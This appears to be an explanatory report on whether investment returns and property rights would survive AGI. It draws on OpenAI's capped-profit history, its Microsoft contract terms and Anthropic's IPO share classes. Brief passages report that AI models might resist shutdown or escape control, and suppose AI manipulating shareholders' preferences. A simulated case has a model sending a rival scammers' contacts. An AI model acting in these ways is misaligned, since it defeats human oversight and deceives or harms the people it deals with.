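# Capturing the value of AGI: whether ownership, investment returns and property rights would survive transformative AI

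## What is in dispute: money, ownership and control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build it, and they fund much of the work by selling investors claims on their future profits. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But some of the people who build and finance this technology say it may end the kind of economy in which such claims have any value. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has warned its own investors that it may be hard to know what role money will play after AGI.

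Economists, AI researchers and investors disagree about how these statements fit together. Some economists expect the owners of machines to receive nearly all income, which would make shares in an AI company about the best asset a person could hold. Critics reply that machines far more capable than people would have no reason to respect people's ownership of shares.

### The vocabulary

The definition of AGI above is close to the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI now relies on the term less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, rewrote the company's principles in 2026 and gave more space to present-day concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

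Other terms for advanced AI have different definitions. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever its skills. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every task. A singularity is a transition, driven by machines that improve machines, so fast and deep that earlier ways of predicting stop working. Someone can expect AGI without expecting a singularity, since machines might take over most jobs across several decades while courts, banks and stock exchanges carried on. Much of the disagreement about property arises because writers have different concepts in mind.

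Capital means everything productive besides human labour, such as factories, chips and robots, and by extension the legal claims on those things. L Rudolf L's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a common reference point in the debate, uses the word for both the goods and the money that can buy them. He added a note because many readers thought he meant only money. The difference matters because a data centre would still be useful if the dollar collapsed.

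The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. If a country earns $100 and pays out $60 in wages, its capital share is 40%. AGI could raise that figure because employers could buy machines to do jobs they now pay people to do. Phil Trammell and Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) that the share could rise greatly, and inequality with it, even if many well-paid jobs remained.

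Shareholders hold a residual claim, the right to whatever a company has left after paying everyone else. If a company takes in $100 million and pays $30 million to staff, $50 million for chips and electricity and $10 million to lenders, its shareholders are left with $10 million. If revenue doubled while those bills stayed the same, they would be left with $110 million, eleven times as much. People who expect AI revenue to grow enormously therefore want shares rather than bonds. But because shareholders come last, their shares can become worthless while the company still pays its staff.

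For any of this to reach shareholders, the developer has to capture value, which means keeping part of the value its technology creates. If a model does $1,000 worth of legal work for a $50 fee, the developer captures 5% of the value and the client keeps the rest. A rival with a similar model could push the fee down to $10, and a government could tax what remained. A company could therefore build AGI that changes the world and still earn rather little from it.

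### A share as an enforced claim

A property right is a claim to use something, sell it or keep others away from it, and it holds only as far as someone enforces it. A share depends almost entirely on enforcement because it is just an entry in a register. Most small investors appear only in their broker's records, while the company's register lists someone else. According to *Keeping capital is the challenge*, ordinary people can invest at all partly because a stake is easy to defend: if someone steals the shares, denies the owner a vote or moves the company's assets into another name, the owner can go to court. The court can order the wrongdoer to put things right, and officials can seize the property of anyone who ignores the order, backed by the police and ultimately the army.

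A farmer whose government collapses may still keep a field by occupying it with a few neighbours, but someone who owns a millionth of a data centre cannot keep their share that way.

The state that protects a register of ownership can also override it. Expropriation is when a stronger party takes property without full payment. Taxation also takes part of people's property, but through a procedure they can vote on. *Dos Capital*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, describes heavy taxes on wealth as the nice way of not respecting private property. Ownership as people know it depends on a party with more force than everyone else mostly choosing to respect the register. AGI could change who that party is, and also its reasons for restraint.

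### Three questions that people run together

The dispute is over whether an economy after AGI would use money at all, whether the claims that people hold today would keep their value in it, and whether owning an AI developer would mean controlling what its AI does. Answering one of these questions leaves the other two open, but people arguing about AGI and wealth often shift from one to another.

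Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, argued that technology able to produce huge quantities of everything would make money useless. Hibbard (2012), in *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money*, replied that at least three kinds of thing would keep their economic value. The first is intelligent matter, which is the most precious thing on Earth now, when human brains are the only example, and which he expected to remain so. Rudolf argues more generally that prices carry information between parties who trade, so a world with many parties will probably have prices, even if no human ever looks at them. He adds that output is finite however fast the economy grows, so something has to settle who gets what. He makes one exception, for a single AI system that plans the whole economy.

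That argument is hard to fault, but it supports money in general and gives little support to any particular currency. *Compute As Money* (2025) presents computing power as a candidate for a new currency. If it were adopted, the value of a person's dollar savings would depend on whether someone with computing power still wanted dollars.

Money could survive even if much of today's wealth did not. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told his fund's clients in November 2026 that superintelligence could destroy as much as $500 trillion of wealth. He wrote that gold would lose its value once machines mined asteroids, and that property would no longer be worth more in a good location once robots could build anything anywhere. *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he also means to save money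 to buy galaxies. The two positions are compatible if some assets keep their value and others do not, but a saver would need to know which.

The slogan "money won't matter after AGI" obscures this distinction because it can be either a prediction about the economy or advice about saving. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has offered both. Mint's *Should you stop saving for retirement?* (2026) quotes him predicting in an interview that money will "stop being relevant at some point". It also quotes his October 29 post calling saving for the distant future "pointless", advice that could be sound even if people kept using money exactly as they do now.

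People who give such advice argue that today's savings may turn into far less wealth later, because a war might intervene, humans might lose control of AI, or the people in charge might distribute wealth through favouritism. Even if savings kept their full value, they might buy little that their owner still lacked. If a small sum paid for every comfort, a second million would add almost nothing, and it is hard to think what anyone could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one.

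People who want to shape the future, and not just live well in it, have a further reason to spend early. World wealth is about $500 trillion, so $1 million is two billionths of it. If saved until after AGI, that million would compete with everyone else's savings for influence, but today it would be a much larger share of the billions of dollars spent on influencing how developers build AI.

Savers have three answers to this. Some desires are never fully satisfied, such as the desire for a much longer life, if extra years can be bought. Most of the $500 trillion would presumably go to private purposes, as most income does today, so a person with an unusual cause might face little competition. And it can make sense to plan mainly for the futures in which planning helps. The strength of these answers depends on what the saver wants the money for and how likely ownership is to survive. Rudolf's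 point about prices is not relevant here, because it shows only that some money would exist.

Control of an AI company can already be separated from ownership, as Anthropic shows. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US regulator before selling shares to the public, sets out the voting rules. The public could buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company set up by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A body of independent trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, uses another special class of stock to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Neither special class carries any right to profits, while some of Anthropic's business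 partners hold stock with a full right to profits and no vote.

Class A holders together have 49.9% of the general vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Wise (2026) concludes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody will be able to outvote the seven founders. The founders do have money at stake, since each also owns more than 240 million Class A shares.

Voting shares give only indirect control over an AI system. Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint managers, managers instruct engineers, and engineers train a model that may not do what they intended. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its makers or users intend. If alignment is poor, shareholders with a majority of the votes control the company but not the AI. A government can also intervene and direct the company, whoever owns it.

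### One shareholder, four outcomes

An investor who bought 100 of those Class A shares at the offering price, $83 according to Anthropic (2026), would have paid $8,300. Mowshowitz argues that what happens to wealth after superintelligence depends on who actually has control, which gives four cases to consider.

Perhaps nobody will control the most capable AI systems. Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If nobody controlled the systems, the register might still show 100 shares, but they would be worth only what the systems chose to honour, quite possibly nothing. The systems might well still use money among themselves.

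A few people running a company or a government might instead control obedient AI and no longer need anyone else's labour, taxes or military service. That group would then decide what the 100 shares were worth, and having its goodwill might matter more than owning them.

Existing law might also hold. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes where that could lead. AI company shares might rise by orders of magnitude during the transition. Afterwards everyone would have equally good AI advice and earn the same return, so the ranking of rich and poor would freeze. Under these conditions the shares would remain a claim on Anthropic's profits. If they rose a hundredfold before the freeze, their owner would have $830,000 and keep roughly that place in the ranking. This assumes that Anthropic captures a good part of the value it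 creates. The owner would have no more say over Claude than before.

Voters might instead keep control of the state and use it to spread the gains, as Mowshowitz would expect if real democratic control lasted. Trammell and Ho compare ways to do this, including cash payments to everyone, a state investment fund and direct grants of shares to citizens. A small shareholder would lose part of their claim to taxes or a compulsory transfer, but the citizen's portion they received in return could easily be worth more. Today's world wealth, divided equally, would come to about $60,000 per person.

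The cases can occur in sequence. For example, courts might enforce the share register for ten years after AGI and then lose the power to do it. A forecast for the shares therefore needs a date as well as an outcome.

Nobody has observed an economy after AGI, so all the evidence about it is indirect. Developers' contracts and charters record what they have promised investors and what they have refused to promise. Some theorists argue that economics itself stops applying at the transition, while others build growth models of an economy in which machines do all the work. Strategic models and political arguments address whether AI systems, or the people who command them, would have reason to leave property alone. Other evidence includes the record of what happened to owners in past upheavals, the prices investors pay now, the profits AI companies make, and detailed schemes for sharing ownership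 more widely.

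## What AI developers have told investors and written into their rules

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory until March 2019, when it set up a company that outsiders could invest in. It expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and it wanted investors to supply the money without taking over the project. OpenAI (2019) called the company "capped-profit" because it limited what investors could earn. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set a lower limit for later investors. Any returns above the limit would go to the original nonprofit, which also controlled the company.

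On those terms, a $1 billion stake could return up to $100 billion. Very few investments return a hundredfold, so a limit that high would rarely matter for an ordinary start-up. OpenAI thought its limit might matter because, if the company succeeded, it expected to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

In a 2019 interview, Sam Altman said that if OpenAI built AGI, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that it was "for sure not okay" for one group of investors to have that. In physics, a light cone is everything that a signal sent from here now could ever reach, so he meant all the wealth our descendants could ever obtain. The journalist Garrison Lovely quoted the remark when he criticised OpenAI's later restructuring, and Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the passage in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest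 Theft In Human History*.

OpenAI was planning for a world in which too few people held too much of the profit. Altman's worry makes sense only if ownership still works after AGI. The company would have to earn money, courts would have to recognise someone's right to it, and the cap would have to bind investors who by then had strong reason to fight it.

The operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, the subsidiary in which Microsoft invested, opened with a prominent warning that investors could lose all their money. OpenAI advised them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be difficult to know what role money would play after AGI. Under the agreement, the company might never make a profit, had no duty to make one, and could put all its cash into research.

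To avoid a race in which safety would suffer, OpenAI was also willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if payouts to investors fell to zero. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts. The company hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI", so the first investors bought a share of profits before anyone knew how the company would make them. Microsoft had only an interest in the subsidiary's profits and did not own part of it in the usual sense. OpenAI's website had described Microsoft as a minority owner, but the company changed the wording in December 2023 to make this clear.

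Employees had even weaker claims. The Aestas (2023) agreement governed a company through which staff held their interests in OpenAI. Its cover page included the notice about never making a profit, but not the lines about donations and the role of money. Staff could not sell their interests without the company's consent. If they left and did not sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days, the company would cancel all their units, including those they had already earned. Altman said in 2024 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But for five years the party that owed the money also wrote the conditions for paying it, and a court would have started from those conditions.

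According to press reports from 2023, OpenAI had agreed to raise its limits on investors' returns by 20% a year from 2025. The limit on a $1 billion stake with the original multiple of 100 would rise from $100 billion in 2025 to about $619 billion in 2035 and about $9.5 trillion in 2050, which is nearly 2% of all the wealth in the world today.

If the investor put in the $1 billion in 2019 and took the whole return in 2050, the stake would reach a fixed limit by growing 16% a year, and everything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. With the rising limit, the stake would have to grow 34% a year for 31 years before the nonprofit got anything from it. Over a long enough period, a limit that rises 20% a year restrains only a company whose profits grow faster than that. OpenAI may well have expected such growth.

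### Why OpenAI gave up the cap

In May 2025 Altman told staff in a letter, *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (2025), that OpenAI would remove its cap on investors' returns and move to ordinary stock. He wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

A company with the only AGI could charge almost whatever its customers could afford, but rivals with similar systems would push prices down. No company would then come close to capturing all the value of AGI. Altman also said OpenAI wanted to "build a brain for the world" and let people use it for nearly anything. In 2019, OpenAI planned for the public to gain from its profits through the nonprofit, but by 2025 it expected the public to gain mainly by using its product.

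One commenter in the online discussion of *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* replied that OpenAI would have given this reason whatever it believed, since it made removing the cap look legitimate and fundraising easier. The objection has some merit, because investors who were sure that competition would keep profits below the cap would have had little reason to care whether it stayed.

But the cap may have come to limit returns even from ordinary success. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine estimated that it allowed investors about $272 billion in total. Within months of the letter, OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, judging by the value Fortune (2025) gave for Microsoft's stake. New investors would have been buying into a company whose expected profits already exceeded what its backers could collect. The cap would therefore make it harder to raise money, even from investors who dismissed talk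 of light cones.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, received about 27%, worth about $135 billion. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Employees and other investors hold the rest. A month earlier, OpenAI had predicted that the nonprofit's stake would make it one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations in the world.

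Critics called this a theft from the nonprofit, which had owned everything above the cap. Whether the nonprofit lost by the exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays its owners. The table compares the two arrangements using Levine's $272 billion and leaves out the warrant. Its last row values OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, a figure Lovely derived from the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of AGI's worth.

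| Total that OpenAI pays its owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | nothing | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $30.9 trillion | $30.6 trillion | $8.0 trillion |

The two arrangements are worth the same to the nonprofit at about $370 billion. Below that, it is better off with shares, which pay something even if OpenAI does only fairly well. Above that, shares leave it worse off, and it loses most if OpenAI builds an AGI that captures enormous value, the case Altman had in mind in 2019.

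The 20% increase complicates the critics' case, though, because if it had applied to the whole $272 billion, investors could have taken about $26 trillion by 2050. The nonprofit would then have received about $5 trillion of the $30.9 trillion, less than its 26% would bring. OpenAI would also have needed to sell more capped claims to pay for more computing, and each sale would have raised the total limit. The nonprofit's loss is therefore large if the profits come soon, but there may be no loss if they take 25 years.

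The campaign Not For Private Gain focused more on OpenAI's duties than on money. Its *An Open Letter* cited OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which commit it to AGI that benefits all of humanity and rule out "the private gain of any person". It also quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the true mission was for AGI to go well, not for OpenAI to build it. The old operating agreement put the company's duty to that mission first. A later letter from the campaign explained that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such overriding duty unless the company writes it into its founding certificate. The campaign also could not tell whether the new company would keep OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI.

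The state officials who oversee charities then won some of this back. OpenAI accepted conditions from the California Attorney General (2025), and from Delaware's, in return for their agreement not to oppose the deal. The directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and a committee of the nonprofit can order the company to hold back a model. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who worked on the campaign, said in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* that the open question was whether the committee would use its powers. At the time it had four part-time volunteer members and no permanent staff.

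### The terms that AGI would have triggered

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI used to contain an "AGI clause". If OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft would lose access to the technology from then on. The clause was meant to let OpenAI sell its early products to an investor without selling AGI itself, which the nonprofit would keep.

At first OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had arrived, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI early to get out of the deal, according to Fortune. The companies then tried a financial test. Simon Willison, a programmer who has traced the history of the clause, cites a December 2024 report by The Information that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion, the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

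This is a strange definition of intelligence, because a system that cured most diseases would fail the test if rivals kept its price low, while a much less capable system could pass by selling well. But it makes sense as a rule about property, because Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI was able to pay it in full. Under this version, AGI did not threaten the early investors' claims, since a system would count as AGI only if it could earn enough to pay them.

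In October 2025 the companies replaced this test with a panel of independent experts, who would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived.

That arrangement lasted six months. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced another amendment, which removed the AGI terms. According to Microsoft, OpenAI will share revenue with it through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage as before and up to a total cap. That percentage is 20, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032, but OpenAI can now license its technology to others and sell through any cloud provider. A person familiar with Microsoft's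 position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear the AGI clause.

So Microsoft gave up something valuable to remove a term about AGI. It may have thought AGI was likely before 2032, or only that OpenAI might claim to have built it. The quoted remark fits the second explanation better, since it concerns the fear of OpenAI "triggering" the clause, which OpenAI could have tried with any impressive model. Either way, Microsoft acted as if a percentage of revenue in 2030 would be worth having. OpenAI now acts in much the same way. It expects to list its shares in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*, and has reportedly offered the US government a stake.

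### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic never had a profit cap and limits investors' power instead. Its prospectus, published in October 2026, refers repeatedly to a "Company Purpose", the development of advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a columnist counted 42 uses of the term in the prospectus and pointed out that Anthropic says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve the purpose.

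Anthropic divides profits and votes among five classes of stock. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* and Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing describe who holds which rights.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
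| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and the Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company run by the seven founders, which holds a single share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of special matters | No |

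Financial Express reports that each continuing founder has one vote within the founders' company on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can decide. Seven business partners invested $26 billion alongside the public offering and received Class N shares at $83, the price the public paid for Class A, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*. Class N shares generally become Class A shares and gain a vote if a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

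The Class E shares are the most unusual because an employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares the employee has pledged to charity. Employees therefore get more say over Anthropic by promising to give away their claim on its profits. These votes matter because, by Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. If so, the five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, have less power than the table suggests. Mowshowitz describes the trust as suited to good corporate governance but doubts that it is suited to AI safety.

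The founders' control can end. According to International Business Times, if fewer than three of them remain at Anthropic for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. The Los Angeles Times reports a delay of about three years. The trust would then be in charge, but Mowshowitz expects this to happen well after the date when Anthropic anticipates the singularity. If he is right, seven people whom nobody outside the company chose would hold the majority vote throughout the period when it mattered most.

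Anthropic's Class A shareholders have a claim on whatever is left after the company pays its bills, and unlike the claim of OpenAI's first investors, theirs has no upper limit. But those bills include roughly $500 billion in promised spending on computing, mostly under contracts Anthropic cannot cancel, according to the Los Angeles Times. The company also does not intend to pay dividends "in the foreseeable future". For now, an owner who wants cash has to sell shares, and a buyer will pay well only if they expect the claim to last.

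Anthropic plans to share the excess through a Public Benefit Fund, which it announced shortly before the prospectus came out. It is committing 5% of its shares to the fund, worth about $75 billion at the offering price, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion counting all potential shares. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline it has yet to disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. If each 50% rise builds on the last, a tenfold rise would allow five additions and bring the fund to 15%. The fund might give money to nonprofits or make "direct distributions to specific populations", in the company's words, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Anthropic counts about 20% of its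 shares as dedicated to public purposes once it includes these pledges and employees' donations.

This is a much weaker promise than the one OpenAI made in 2019, which would have given its nonprofit every extra dollar once investors reached their limits on returns. Anthropic's fund receives a slowly rising fraction, and only if the board agrees. Anthropic also owns the fund outright, so while that lasts, no outside body has a right to the shares in it. But the fund can start spending while the company is still growing, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit would have had to wait for investors to reach their limits.

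Anthropic devotes 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risk factors, the part of a prospectus that lists what could hurt investors. SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Besides loss of control and misuse, Anthropic warns that its models now help build their successors, and that this could happen faster than it can test them. It also warns that an accident could cause damage too large for any insurer to cover, and it lists AI-specific taxes as a risk.

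Anthropic's IPO filing seems to have no equivalent of OpenAI's remark about money. Neither the press accounts nor Mowshowitz's reading mentions a warning that money could lose its role, or that shares might become meaningless even if the company succeeded. The closest passage is about jobs and growth. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic expects "economic disruption, similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude", and mentions its $200 million commitment to study the effects with governments. People usually describe the industrial revolution in similar terms, and most stock exchanges and property registers survived it.

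But Anthropic also tells investors to expect "Powerful AI" that can exceed top human experts in nearly all cognitive domains, run laboratory equipment and robots, and work for weeks with little supervision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*. Such a system would meet or exceed this report's definition of AGI. Anthropic is telling the public that it will build this and that its shares will continue to represent ownership in the company.

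### How seriously to take the warnings

The most ordinary explanation for such passages is that shareholders can sue a company that hid a known danger, so its lawyers list every danger they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Investors can learn little about managers' beliefs from a warning written for this reason, since the company would include it even if its managers thought the danger remote.

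A warning that AI might make money obsolete can also advertise how valuable AI could be. The historian Margaret O'Mara told The Straits Times that AI differs from earlier technologies because the companies building it call it both world-changing and dangerous, whereas dotcom companies could promise growth that was both big and safe. Anthropic's prospectus includes the phrase "potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings", which could describe either a risk or a selling point. Buyers were not put off, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026).

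Mowshowitz, who worries about AI, thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, because the company wants investors to see it as a normal business. His reading suggests that Anthropic isn't exaggerating for effect. He also points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. Nobody can earn more by preparing for that outcome, so an investor might ignore the worst warnings when choosing between shares and bonds.

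The concessions developers made are better evidence of what they believed than their written statements. In 2019 OpenAI accepted a cap on investors' returns that must have put off some investors, and a contract that could have ended Microsoft's rights. Because it accepted these terms despite their drawbacks, OpenAI probably meant what it said about AGI at the time. It dropped both terms when it needed far more money. Terms about control have lasted better. The nonprofit still chooses OpenAI's directors, and Anthropic's founders kept their 50.1% when the company moved to the stock exchange. Developers have been more willing to give investors profits than votes. The Los Angeles Times columnist is sceptical even of the rules that remain, and recalls that Google went public under the motto "Don't be evil" and within eight years had paid a record civil penalty over its users' privacy.

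OpenAI's sentence about money is harder to explain as legal protection. If money lost its role after AGI, no investor would sue to recover any. The sentence could help OpenAI in court only if money still mattered and the investors had received none, and the rest of the notice, including its statement that the company might never make a profit, already covered that case. Someone at OpenAI apparently included the sentence because they thought it was true, or because they wanted investors who would not mind if it was.

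## The argument that economic reasoning fails across the transition

OpenAI's remark about money is a narrow case of an older claim that people cannot know much about what would happen after a singularity. If that claim is true, it undermines every forecast about shares and property, hopeful or bleak.

### Vinge's wall

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the claim its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that people would create intelligence greater than their own within thirty years, and called this event a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

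Vinge argued that animals adapt only as fast as natural selection works, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out ideas in their heads. He thought machines that ran such trials even faster would leave human history as far behind as humans had left the other animals. They would also design better machines, which would speed things up again. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had met the problem first, and that they felt "an opaque wall across the future" because careful extrapolation soon led them to things they could not describe.

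He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman machine would think as a person does, only much faster. A strongly superhuman one would think in ways no person could. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would produce any human insight. Economists can handle the weak kind fairly easily, since they can count a machine that does a year's work in an hour as about 2,000 workers, but they have no such conversion for the strong kind.

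Vinge admitted that he could offer only analogies for what would follow. He compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly about anything, whereas people can, and already know a good deal about minds in general.

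Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) continued the argument by email. The programmer Hal Finney pointed out that even insects predict some human behaviour. Butterflies flee large animals, which helps them escape people with nets, and cockroaches do well in human houses.

Vinge retreated to the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, though his intuition still favoured the stronger version. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, concluded that they really disagreed about timing. Most people accept that they can't picture their descendants a billion years from now, but Vinge expected the same strangeness within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson thought Vinge had given no argument for that speed. He pointed out that economic growth had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains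 ran no faster, and that computers had become enormously faster over the past century without much effect on growth.

Vinge's milder claim does not rule out prediction. It is a reason to distrust models that economists have fitted to past data, but a forecaster would need to know which parts of those models to distrust.

### Six assumptions about an economy of people

In a February 2026 essay, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that most economic modelling of the world after AGI is irrelevant or misleading, and that readers who rely on it end up more confused than if they had simply decided the subject was too hard. He says the mathematics is usually right. The difficult part is deciding what to leave out when reducing the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. Economists made those decisions for an economy of people, and some are so basic that nobody writes them down.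 Six of them bear on ownership.

**Textbook models assume that only humans consume.** Part of each year's output goes to investment and government, and people consume the rest. Companies seek profit, but it ends up with human owners and workers, who spend it. An AI with its own goals, and property to pursue them with, would also be a consumer. Growth would then not imply that people were better off. Suppose people consumed the whole output of 100, and output then grew to 1,000 while AI systems used 950 for their own purposes. People would be left with 50, half as much as before.

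Economists mostly take people's preferences as given and stable, which lets them treat a voluntary sale as good for both sides. Kulveit compares people who deal with far more capable AI to a five-year-old with parents. Parents can change what the child wants, often just by pointing out consequences or offering something new. If an AI could persuade shareholders as easily, they might voluntarily sell their shares for very little, or keep them and vote as it advised. Kulveit suggests that adults might then need the kind of legal protection that children have now, in which case economists could no longer start from free choice. One reader replied that many countries already protect people from addictive products and remain broadly liberal.

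Economists usually assume that someone defines and enforces property rights, so owners keep earning returns on their capital. Kulveit objects that this takes for granted a state able and willing to protect owners impartially. Economists could allow for failed enforcement by adding a yearly chance of loss. If owners had a 5% chance each year of losing everything, they would have about a 21% chance of still owning anything after 30 years, however high the return. But growth theory gives no basis for choosing 5%, and the forecast depends heavily on that number.

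Economists assume that agents can be counted. To predict a price, for example, they need to know how many sellers there are. But AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, so the number of sellers may not be well defined. A thousand companies run by copies of one model might compete fiercely, or they might settle on the same high price without discussing it.

Copying also weakens the usual argument that people will always have paid work. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from her legal work. This principle, which economists call comparative advantage, protects the secretary because the lawyer can't be copied. If she could run a copy of herself for ten cents an hour, she would pay a secretary no more than that. Kulveit says the theory would remain literally true even if wages fell to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage.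 With a minimum of $10 an hour, that is a tenth of a cent, and few employers would bother to hire anyone for so little benefit.

Ronald Coase explained in 1937 that companies exist because giving instructions in-house can cost less than finding and policing contractors. AI could greatly reduce both costs, so companies might grow or might dissolve into networks of contracts. This matters to shareholders because their residual claim covers only what is left inside their company. Another reader doubted that contracting would get cheaper, since AI makes fraud easier. In one simulated vending business, a rival asked Claude Opus 4.6 for good suppliers, and it sent contact details for scammers.

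**Capital differs from labour.** A standard formula for output is Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponents give the shares of income, so workers receive two-thirds. Owners can buy and accumulate capital, but nobody can own a worker, and the number of workers changes slowly. AIs would multiply like machines but make decisions like workers. If economists counted them as labour, two-thirds of income would be AI "wages", and the formula doesn't show whether those would go to the AIs or their owners. Slavery raised the same difficulty, since slaves were both workers and property.

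Economists can fix some of these problems themselves. In *Hardware and software*, a Brookings Institution working paper, the Polish economist Jakub Growiec and his co-authors replace capital and labour with hardware and software. Hardware is everything that performs physical action, including muscles, machines and chips, and software is everything that processes information, including human thought. AI fits easily into this framework, but economists still have to decide who owns the software.

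One sympathetic reader asked Kulveit for a model whose conclusions fail, because forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share do not seem to depend on who consumes. Kulveit named a 2024 paper in which Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.07% a year to growth, and an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on inequality once machines do all the work. In his own judgement, the chance that the central assumptions would hold was around one in a thousand for Acemoglu and one in a hundred for Trammell. The reader's point and Kulveit's are compatible, because forecasting how much an economy will produce takes fewer of the six assumptions than forecasting who will be rich in it.

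### Ten considerations at 60%

Kulveit calls a consideration crucial if it could reverse an analysis's result. He asks readers to imagine an analysis that ignores ten of these, where the usual view of each has a 60% chance of being right. The analysis would then hold in about 0.6% of possible worlds (0.6^10 ≈ 0.006).

The multiplication is correct only if the ten are independent, meaning that the answer to one gives no information about the others. If they are linked, the result changes a great deal.

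| How the ten considerations are related | Chance that all ten go the usual way |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.6% |
| Once the first goes the usual way, each later one has an 80% chance of following | 8% |
| The same, with a 90% chance | 23% |
| All ten stand or fall together | 60% |
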